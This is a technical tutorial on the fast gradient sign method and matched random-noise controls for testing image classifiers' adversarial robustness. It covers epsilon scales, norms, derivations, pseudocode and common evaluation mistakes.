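# The fast gradient sign method and random noise as reference attacks on image classifiers: choosing, showing and scheduling the perturbation size

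## Classifiers, perturbations and the meaning of epsilon

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "7". Small changes to those values, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the array of changes the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an early way to compute a perturbation and takes very little computation. It changes every pixel value by the same small amount, epsilon, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Random noise of the same size changes the pixels just as much but uses no information about the classifier. Running both on the same images shows how much of the damage is due to the direction of the change and how much any change of that size would do.

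### From pixel values to a loss

A picture enters the classifier as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels with one value each, or 784 numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a chain of layers, where the output of one layer is the input of the next. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) writes this chain as nested functions. The last layer returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

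Training needs a finer measure of error than right or wrong, and most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. The software first converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the true class. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, where z stands for the scores and y for the true class:

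loss = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j

Suppose a three-class classifier gives the true class a score of 2 and the other classes scores of 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the predicted label is correct and the loss is 0.41. If a change to the image swaps the two highest scores, the true class's probability drops to 0.24, the predicted label is wrong and the loss rises to 1.41. An attacker who wants a wrong label can therefore look for changes that raise the loss.

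During training, the software computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation, backpropagation, can continue past the first layer to the image. This gives the input gradient, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. An entry of +3 means that raising the pixel value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.03. If the entry is −3, lowering the value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about the same amount. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does.

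### The discovery of 2013 and the need for a cheap attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attacks of this kind to 1988 and describes work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that such perturbations also exist for deep image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and co-authors independently developed a gradient-based attack in the same year. Szegedy's group treated the attack as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to a class the attacker chooses. They solved it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many rounds, each of which needs fresh gradients from the network.

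Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall that on some data sets, including ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals, and that one adversarial example often fooled several networks with different designs or different training data. Training on adversarial examples looked like a possible remedy, but it was impractical at the time because it meant running the slow optimiser inside the training loop. To avoid this, they introduced FGSM, which replaces the search with a single input gradient and keeps only its signs.

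### Epsilon and the size of a perturbation

To compare attacks, an evaluator has to hold the size of the perturbation fixed, and a norm expresses that size as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 0.02, lowers another by 0.03 and leaves the rest alone, its L-infinity norm is 0.03. Epsilon is the upper limit on this norm, so, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains, the attacker can't change any pixel by more than epsilon. The limit doesn't restrict how many pixels change, and FGSM usually changes nearly all of them.

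The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It grows with the number of changed pixels. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 28 × 0.0314, about 0.88, while the L-infinity norm stays at 0.0314. In practice the L2 norm is lower because of clamping, which resets any value outside the valid pixel range to the nearest valid one. MNIST images are mostly black background, and clamping cancels any change that would make a black pixel darker. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured FGSM perturbations on 1,000 MNIST images at an epsilon of 8/255 and found a mean L2 norm of 0.67.

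An epsilon under the L2 norm has no fixed equivalent under the L∞ norm, or vice versa. When Ismalej and colleagues ran an attack with an L2 limit of 0.5, the perturbation's L2 norm was only 0.38, but its largest single-pixel change averaged 0.068, more than twice 8/255, because the attack had concentrated its change on fewer pixels. Readers therefore can't interpret "epsilon = 0.5" unless the report also names the norm.

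Even with the norm and epsilon fixed, two attacks can differ greatly in strength. Ismalej and colleagues also tried an attack that rescales the whole input gradient until its largest entry equals epsilon, so that one pixel moves by the full amount and most move by much less. At 8/255, this attack lowered the accuracy of a normally trained network from 89.3% to 83.8%. FGSM at the same epsilon lowered it to 66.1%, with a perturbation about four times as large in L2 norm. The networks were small and trained on only 1,000 digits, so the percentages will not carry over to other models, but the mechanism will. It also matters for the noise control, because noise with values spread between −epsilon and +epsilon stays within the limit but moves most pixels less than FGSM does.

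This limit is meant to guarantee that the true label stays the same, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot turn one object into another. It matches human perception only loosely. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change individual pixel values by nearly their whole range, yet a person would hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined and testable. They add that a classifier that fails within such a limit will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks.

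### Converting epsilon between pixel scales

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most research code divides by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, and some code rescales to the range from −1 to 1. Epsilon has to be on the same scale as the images. It is safest to record epsilon as a fraction of the pixel range, then multiply that fraction by the width of the range (255, 1 or 2) to get the value used in the code.

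| Epsilon as a fraction of the range | On a 0 to 255 scale | On a 0 to 1 scale | On a −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 32/255 | 32 | 0.125 | 0.251 |

The same decimal appears in different rows, which leads to mistakes. Someone who copies 0.063 from code that uses the −1 to 1 scale into code that uses the 0 to 1 scale doubles the attack from 8/255 to 16/255. On the normally trained networks of Ismalej and colleagues, that doubling lowered accuracy under FGSM from 66.1% to 29.6%. Making the attack too weak is a more dangerous mistake because it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. An epsilon of 0.031 on images that still run from 0 to 255 changes each pixel by a thirtieth of one brightness level, which is effectively no attack,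 so the classifier appears to resist it perfectly.

Many pipelines also standardise their images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect epsilon, but the division means that epsilon must be divided by the standard deviation too. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, an epsilon of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, each needs its own epsilon. It is simpler to attack the image on the 0 to 1 scale and treat standardisation as the classifier's first layer.

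Epsilon values in older papers need care because they may not be on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. In the best-known FGSM picture, Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of .007 to make GoogLeNet classify a panda as a "gibbon". On a 0 to 1 scale, that would be nearly two brightness levels, but according to their caption it equals one level, the smallest step of an 8-bit image, after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers. For CIFAR-10 they used an epsilon of .1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a reader has to check the preprocessing code before comparing that figure with a modern 8/255.

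### Accuracy, access and the stronger attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack at a named epsilon. Both are measured on the whole test set, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack normally counts against it in both. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate on only the images that the classifier originally labeled correctly, so this rate and robust accuracy do not add up to 100%.

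FGSM requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the classifier, including the weights needed to compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Assuming white-box access is generous to a real attacker, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual stronger attack to try after FGSM. It takes many small steps along the sign of the input gradient, recomputing the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step version of the same search for the highest loss within the limit. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST to a clean accuracy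 of 98.63%. At an epsilon of 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 38 brightness levels, its robust accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD with 20 steps.

PGD can also fail, and Croce and Hein trace some of its failures to a badly chosen step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident. They propose AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one that uses no gradients. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that had scored more than 120 defences with AutoAttack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark.

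Adversarial training means training the classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels, recomputing the perturbations against the current weights. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems: the attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and training searches for weights that keep that loss low. Clean accuracy is almost no guide to whether a network has been trained this way. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 99.36% and a robust accuracy of 0.29% under a 50-step PGD attack. After adversarial training with PGD, a network of the same design reached 98.71% and 93.86%.

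A usable robustness claim combines these terms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example: 90% accuracy under L-infinity distortion with an epsilon of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. The claim would be more complete with the pixel scale, since 0.031 corresponds to 8/255 only if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and with a list of the attacks used to measure the 90%.

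### What a reference attack is for

FGSM and random noise serve as reference attacks for comparison because they are repeatable and need little computation. FGSM has one setting, epsilon, and needs one gradient per image. For given weights and a given image, it produces the same perturbation every time, apart from small numerical differences, so two laboratories can check each other's results. Random noise needs no gradient, and recording the random seed makes it equally repeatable. Both attacks are good for checking whether a change to the model, data or code has affected the result.

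FGSM and random noise cannot prove that a classifier is secure. If FGSM turns a correct label into a wrong one, it has found a real failure within epsilon, but if the label doesn't change, it has ruled out only one of an enormous number of perturbations. Noise is even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. They regard surviving a standard attack as necessary but far from sufficient, because a defence has to withstand every attack inside the limit, including those designed specifically against it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, many of which had relied on PGD or on weaker related attacks such as FGSM. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded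 ten percentage points.

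## Computing a fast gradient sign perturbation

FGSM computes a perturbed image x' from an original image x in a single line:

x' = x + epsilon × sign(g)

Here g is the input gradient. The sign function turns each entry of g into +1 if it is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if exactly zero. A pixel value with a gradient entry of 3 and one with an entry of 0.0003 both rise by epsilon. Under an L-infinity limit, discarding the sizes does not weaken the attack, even though the first pixel value affects the loss ten thousand times as strongly as the second.

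### Why the sign is the best move under a per-pixel limit

Finding the highest loss within epsilon of an image is hard for a deep network, because the loss can bend in complicated ways as the pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues worked instead with the first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope around the image. If δ stands for the perturbation and the image has n pixel values, the approximation is:

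loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can't change loss(x), so only the sum matters. Each term in it involves one pixel value, and the L-infinity limit also applies to each pixel value separately: δᵢ can lie anywhere between −epsilon and +epsilon, whatever happens to the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. That gives δᵢ = epsilon × sign(gᵢ), and the term becomes epsilon × |gᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives:

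largest rise in the linearised loss = epsilon × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. With three pixel values, a gradient of (3, −0.5, 0.1) and an epsilon of 0.01, the best perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the linearised loss rises by 0.01 × 3.6 = 0.036. Leaving the third pixel unchanged because its gradient is small would reduce this rise by 0.001, and the pixel's unused allowance can't go to another pixel.

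### A linear example with 784 inputs

A linear classifier shows how much these small changes can add up to. Suppose it multiplies each of the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and epsilon is 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.1 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.1 from each pixel with a negative weight. Every pixel then contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 in the same direction, and the score shifts by:

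784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.568

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel out. The calculation assumes that no pixel reaches the end of its range.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general result as epsilon × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of inputs. MIT's *lecture 11* gives the same quantity as epsilon times the L1 norm of the weights. The derivation in the original paper omits epsilon from the best perturbation, which is printed as sign(w), but the final result includes it.

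As the number of pixels grows, the shift in the score grows too, but the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so changes that small should not affect a classifier's output. In the 784-input example, an epsilon of 1/255 shifts the score by only 0.06. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with weights of the same magnitude the shift would be 11.8. Real weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs, which weakens the effect. If they shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, as they do under common initialisation methods, the shift grows about 14-fold instead of 192-fold.

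### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability for one of two classes. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y × score)). The pixels affect this loss only through the score, and the loss always rises as the score moves away from the true class. So the perturbation that moves the score furthest in that direction raises the loss most, and FGSM finds it exactly.

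The perturbation is exact, but the predicted rise in the loss is only approximate. Suppose the 784-input classifier gives an image of the positive class a score of 1, which means a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. FGSM lowers the score to −0.568 and the probability to 0.36, so the label changes. The first-order approximation predicts a rise in the loss of 0.42, but the actual rise is 0.70 because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

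With more than two classes, even a linear classifier can lose this guarantee, because each class has its own weights and a single perturbation usually can't align with all of them. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, point out that finding the exact worst-case perturbation is already difficult for a linear regression model with a weight matrix.

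In a deep network, the gradient changes between x and x'. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) writes out the remainder that the first-order approximation omits, then neglects it by assuming that each step is very small. FGSM takes a single step of size epsilon, so this assumption becomes less accurate as epsilon grows.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to work anyway, because designers deliberately build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train. The ReLU, a common part, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, report that later work often calls this idea the "linearity hypothesis". To illustrate it, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's ten class scores for a single handwritten 4 while varying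 epsilon along the FGSM direction. The scores followed straight segments joined at kinks, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of epsilon. One digit is weak evidence about networks in general, but the plot does show why a single gradient can be enough.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM produced an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for epsilon between 2/255 and 32/255, so making the step 16 times as long made little difference. They also compared three attacks on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images and an epsilon of 16/255. FGSM gave an error rate of 65%. Taking many steps of one brightness level, with a fresh gradient each time, gave 78%. Taking the small steps towards the class the network rated least likely gave 100% after rounding. In this comparison, using only one gradient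 therefore explains part of FGSM's weakness, but the choice of which loss to raise or lower explains more of it.

### The results of 2014

The best-known result in the original paper is an image of a panda that was classified as a "gibbon" after a perturbation with an epsilon of .007. This single example shows that such failures exist but not how common they are, so the error rates on whole test sets are more informative.

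In their simplest test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images perturbed by FGSM at an epsilon of .25. The input gradient of logistic regression has the same signs for every image of a class, so FGSM added one fixed pattern to all the 3s and its negative to all the 7s. A person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with either digit.

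They then attacked several classifiers that distinguish all ten classes:

| Classifier | Data | Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | .25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | .25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | .25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its mistakes |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | .1 | 87.15% | 96.6% on the wrong labels |

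The shallow softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to ten classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so it is piecewise linear. An RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to almost zero on those mistakes. The maxout networks assigned very high confidence to their wrong answers. This fits the linear explanation, since a linear score keeps growing as the image moves further in the same direction.

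Combining networks gave little protection against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member.

An epsilon of .25 is a large change, about 64 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people still read the perturbed digits easily. The error rate also depends heavily on the network. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a small convolutional network on MNIST at the same epsilon and gets an error rate of 67%, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network.

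### The procedure

The following steps compute the attack and record whether it worked.

1. Load the final weights and put the classifier in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and stops batch normalisation from using the statistics of the current batch.
2. Load the image with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the classifier expects standardised images, make standardisation its first layer.
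3. Run the image through the classifier and compute the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the image to get the input gradient.
5. Take the sign of each entry, multiply by epsilon and add the result to the image.
6. Clamp every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Classify the perturbed image with the same weights, still in evaluation mode.
8. Count the image towards robust accuracy only if the label was correct both before and after the attack. Save the largest pixel change and both losses for checking.

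In pseudocode:

```
model.eval()
clean_scores = model(standardise(x))        # x runs from 0 to 1
clean_loss   = cross_entropy(clean_scores, y)
g            = gradient(clean_loss, x)
x_adv        = clamp(x + epsilon * sign(g), 0, 1)
adv_scores   = model(standardise(x_adv))
adv_loss     = cross_entropy(adv_scores, y)
survived     = argmax(clean_scores) == y and argmax(adv_scores) == y
```

The software can process many images in one batch. Averaging the loss over the batch divides each image's gradient by the batch size but does not change its signs.

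Inkawhich's tutorial uses a slightly different order. It computes the gradient on the standardised image, converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale, adds the perturbation, clamps the result and standardises it again. This gives the same perturbation, because standardisation divides pixel values by a positive number, which changes the size of the gradient but not its signs.

The tutorial is also useful for testing new code, because it provides the trained network and prints the results for the full MNIST test set. Accuracy is 98.73% at an epsilon of 0, 90.59% at 0.1 and 16.54% at 0.3. According to the commentary, accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, about 10% for ten classes, at an epsilon between 0.25 and 0.3. This disagrees with the printed results, which a new implementation should aim to match.

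### Choosing the label, the target and the norm

The formula uses the true label, but some implementations use the label that the classifier predicts for the clean image. The two versions give the same perturbation unless that prediction is wrong. In that case, using the true label pushes the image further from the correct class, while using the predicted label pushes it away from the wrong class and may accidentally correct the prediction. This difference does not affect robust accuracy if an image counts only when the classifier labels it correctly both before and after the attack. Kurakin and colleagues recommend the predicted label for evaluation, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.

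A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t. It computes the loss for t and moves the image in the direction that lowers it:

x' = x − epsilon × sign(gradient of the loss for t)

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe the targeted version of the method as one step of gradient descent on the loss for the target class. Kurakin and colleagues tried both a random class and the least likely class as the target. Akhtar and Mian remark that a random target can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one dog breed with another. A report of a targeted attack should state what counts as success, since the classifier may stop assigning the true label without assigning the target label.

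Changing the norm changes the formula. Lyu and colleagues solved the linearised problem for the whole family of Lp norms, which includes L1, L2 and L-infinity:

δᵢ = epsilon × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(1/(p − 1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖g‖q is the Lq norm of the gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to zero, so the bracketed factor becomes 1 and only the sign is left. The next table applies the formula to the 784-input example, with epsilon set to 0.1 in every row.

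| Norm that epsilon limits | Best perturbation | Rise in the linearised loss | Shift in the example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | epsilon × sign(g) | epsilon × L1 norm of g | 1.568 |
| L2 | epsilon × g / L2 norm of g | epsilon × L2 norm of g | 0.056 |
| L1 | all of epsilon on the pixel with the largest gradient | epsilon × largest entry of g | 0.002 |

An L2 attack would need an epsilon of 2.8 to match the 1.568 of FGSM. It would then produce the same perturbation, because all the weights in this example have equal magnitude. The entries of real gradients differ in magnitude. If they follow a bell curve around zero, an L2 attack raises the linearised loss by about a quarter more than FGSM does for the same L2 distance, but it changes some pixels by more than the L-infinity limit.

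In CleverHans, an attack library, "Fast Gradient Method" covers every norm and "Fast Gradient Sign Method" means the L-infinity version. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the same distinction. Readers therefore need to know which norm a result labelled "FGM" used before comparing it with an FGSM result.

Clamping is also optional in some software. Torchattacks, another attack library, always clamps pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Captum, a PyTorch library, sets the lower bound to minus infinity by default, so pixels can become darker than black. Without clamping, the classifier receives images that no file could store, and the attack may look stronger than it is. Suppose that 300 of the 784 pixels in the linear example are already black and the attack needs to darken them. Clamping cancels their contributions,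 and the shift drops from 1.568 to 0.968.

### Common mistakes and how they show

Recording the accuracy, the loss and the largest pixel change is enough to catch most mistakes. At an epsilon of zero, the attack should leave the image and the accuracy unchanged. At any other epsilon, the largest pixel change should equal epsilon, apart from clamping and tiny numerical errors, and the loss should rise on most images.

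A frequent mistake is to add epsilon after normalisation. Inkawhich's tutorial normalises with a standard deviation of 0.3081, so adding 0.1 to a normalised image changes the real pixel values by only 0.031, less than a third of the stated size. The tutorial's network would then have an accuracy above 96.3%, the printed result for an epsilon of 0.05, instead of the 90.59% expected for 0.1. Measuring the largest pixel change on the 0 to 1 scale reveals the error immediately.

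Clamping the standardised image to the range from 0 to 1 changes the image even when epsilon is zero. On the standardised scale, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82, so the clamp turns the black background dark grey and the white strokes mid-grey.

Copying a perturbation size from an older paper can cause the same problem. The .1 that Goodfellow and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed data. If the preprocessing only rescaled pixels from a standard deviation of 0.25 to one of 0.5, the .1 would correspond to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 brightness levels. Code that adds 0.1 to pixels on the 0 to 1 scale would then make the perturbation twice as large as theirs.

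If dropout stays on, the gradient comes from a randomly thinned version of the network. Inkawhich's network has two dropout layers, which disable 25% and 50% of their units at random. Running the attack twice on the same image then gives two different perturbations, when FGSM should give the same one each time. If dropout is also on during classification, accuracy at an epsilon of zero drops and varies between runs. If it is on only during the gradient computation, that accuracy looks normal, so running the attack twice is the better test.

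Leaving out the sign function makes the attack much too weak. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) make this mistake in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, in an equation for FGSM that adds epsilon times the gradient itself. Applied to the score in the 784-input example, that equation changes each pixel by 0.002 instead of 0.1, and the score by 0.031, a fiftieth of the correct amount. Without the sign function, the perturbation is weakest on images that the classifier labels with high confidence, because their loss gradients are smallest. The largest pixel change is usually far below epsilon and differs from image to image.

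An FGSM perturbation with the wrong sign helps the classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the targeted form of FGSM, which subtracts the sign of the gradient. Using that formula with the true label lowers the loss, and accuracy can rise above clean accuracy. In targeted mode, Torchattacks negates the loss and still adds the perturbation, so the same line of code serves both targeted and untargeted attacks.

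Sometimes the code is correct but the gradient is zero. In *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user found that FGSM had no effect on a trained MNIST network at any epsilon. The network passed its scores through tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. After training, the scores had rounded to exactly those values, so small changes to the image no longer affected the loss. Removing the tanh step restored the gradients. Counting the images whose gradient is entirely zero helps catch this problem, because accuracy alone would have made the network look perfectly robust.

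Using the wrong copy of the weights is harder to notice, because FGSM perturbations often work on other networks too. On the 1,000 images of Kurakin and colleagues, perturbations computed on one Inception v3 network gave an error rate of 65% on that network and 52% on a second Inception v3 trained from different random weights. An evaluator who computes gradients on one checkpoint and measures accuracy on another can therefore get a plausible but weaker attack. Recording a checksum of the weights at both steps rules this out.

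Saving the perturbed image can also damage the attack. Papernot and colleagues warn that a perturbation can fool a model that accepts 32-bit inputs and yet be too small for an 8-bit image to store. Ordinary rounding removes any change below half a brightness level, about 0.002 on the 0 to 1 scale. An epsilon of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, so rounding moves pixels by 25 or 26 levels, and the larger change exceeds the limit. Code that cuts off the decimals can also lose a whole level when a value that should be 108 comes out as 107.9999. Typically, the attack works in memory but fails or changes strength once the software reloads the file. Choosing epsilon as a whole number of levels, rounding before converting to integers and saving in a lossless format such as PNG help avoid this problem. Measuring accuracy again on the reloaded images shows whether it remains.

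## Running random noise of the same size as a control

The random-noise control separates the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of its direction. An evaluator measures accuracy on the same test images three times: unmodified, with noise and with FGSM. Suppose the results are 90%, 88% and 30%. Random noise of this size lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, and using the input gradient to choose the direction lowers it by another 58. If accuracy under noise were 35% instead, the classifier would be failing under almost any disturbance of this size, and very little of the drop would be due to the gradient.

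### Three kinds of noise

The comparison works only if the noise really is as large as the FGSM perturbation, and "the same epsilon" doesn't guarantee that. Evaluators use three kinds of noise:

- Random signs: the software adds or subtracts exactly epsilon for each pixel value, with equal probability.
- Uniform noise: each change can take any value between −epsilon and +epsilon, all equally likely.
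- Gaussian noise: each change comes from a bell curve around zero, whose standard deviation sets the typical size.

The table compares them with FGSM on an image with 784 pixel values at an epsilon of 0.1, before clamping.

| Perturbation | Largest pixel change | L2 norm | Pixels changed by more than epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 2.8 | none |
| Random signs | 0.1 | 2.8 | none |
| Uniform noise | just under 0.1 | about 1.6 | none |
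| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.33 | about 2.8 | about 32% |
| The same Gaussian noise, cut off at ±0.1 | 0.1 | about 2.0 | none |

For uniform noise, the average squared change is epsilon²/3, so the L2 norm is smaller than FGSM's by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Widening the range by the same factor would match FGSM's L2 norm, but about 42% of the pixels would then change by more than epsilon. Gaussian noise has no limit per pixel, so if it is scaled to match FGSM's L2 norm, some pixels will also change by more than epsilon. Clipping the noise to epsilon would prevent this but make its L2 norm smaller than FGSM's.

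Random signs match FGSM in both norms. They are also the closest match because only the choice of signs differs, and FGSM could have produced any random-sign perturbation given a gradient with those signs.

Matching the L2 and L-infinity limits by volume is unsuitable for a noise control, because noise within the matched L2 limit has less than half the L2 norm of an FGSM perturbation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, wanted to compare limits under the two norms fairly. They calculated that, for images with many pixels, the two limits allow equally large sets of perturbations when the L2 limit is about 0.48 × epsilon × √n, where n is the number of pixel values.

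Clamping can make random noise and an FGSM perturbation differ in size even if they matched beforehand. Suppose that 80% of the pixels in an MNIST digit are black and epsilon is 8/255. Random signs would darken half of the black pixels, so clamping cancels 40% of all the changes and the L2 norm drops from 0.88 to 0.68. FGSM's L2 norm may drop by a different amount, because its signs may darken more or fewer than half of the black pixels. The clamped noise also no longer averages to zero, since black pixels can only become brighter. Evaluators should therefore record the L2 norm of both perturbations after clamping.

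### Running the control

The noise replaces one line of the FGSM procedure, and everything else should stay the same, including the images, weights, evaluation mode and clamp.

```
set_seed(0)
signs        = random_choice([-1, +1], shape = x.shape)
x_noise      = clamp(x + epsilon * signs, 0, 1)
noise_scores = model(standardise(x_noise))
```

Every pixel value in every image needs its own random sign. If the code reuses one pattern for a whole batch, the result depends heavily on that pattern. If the three colour values of a pixel share one sign, the noise becomes grey, and their effects on the classifier's score can add up instead of partly cancelling. In a linear classifier, this can make the typical shift in the score up to 1.73 times as large.

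The file format can also affect a classifier's accuracy on noisy images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet classifier trained on Gaussian noise. At the strongest Gaussian noise level in a standard benchmark, its accuracy was 57% when the software added the noise in memory, but 10% on the benchmark's published JPEG files. The two versions look nearly identical to a person. An evaluator who saves the control images as JPEGs could therefore blame the noise for errors caused by compression.

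### The square-root gap in the 784-input example

The linear classifier from the previous section shows why noise of the same size usually has so little effect. At an epsilon of 0.1, each of the 784 pixel values moves the score up or down by 0.002, and FGSM makes all these changes go in the same direction, which shifts the score by 1.568.

With random signs, each pixel is equally likely to push the score up or down, so the average shift is 0. The contributions are independent, which means that their variances add up:

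variance of the shift = 784 × 0.002² = 0.003136

standard deviation of the shift = √784 × 0.002 = 28 × 0.002 = 0.056

The FGSM shift is 28 times this standard deviation because the image has 784 pixels, and 28 is the square root of 784. FGSM's effect grows with the number of pixels, while the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. Uniform noise has an even smaller effect, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

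FGSM changes the label of an image with a score of 1. Noise would have to shift the score by about 18 standard deviations to do the same, which is practically impossible. Random signs would need an epsilon of 2.8, nearly three times the whole pixel range, for 1.568 to be a typical shift.

Random noise mainly affects images that are close to the boundary between two labels. For an image with a score of 0.05, about 19% of noise draws change the label. But noise is just as likely to correct an image that the classifier narrowly gets wrong, so some of the effect on accuracy cancels out.

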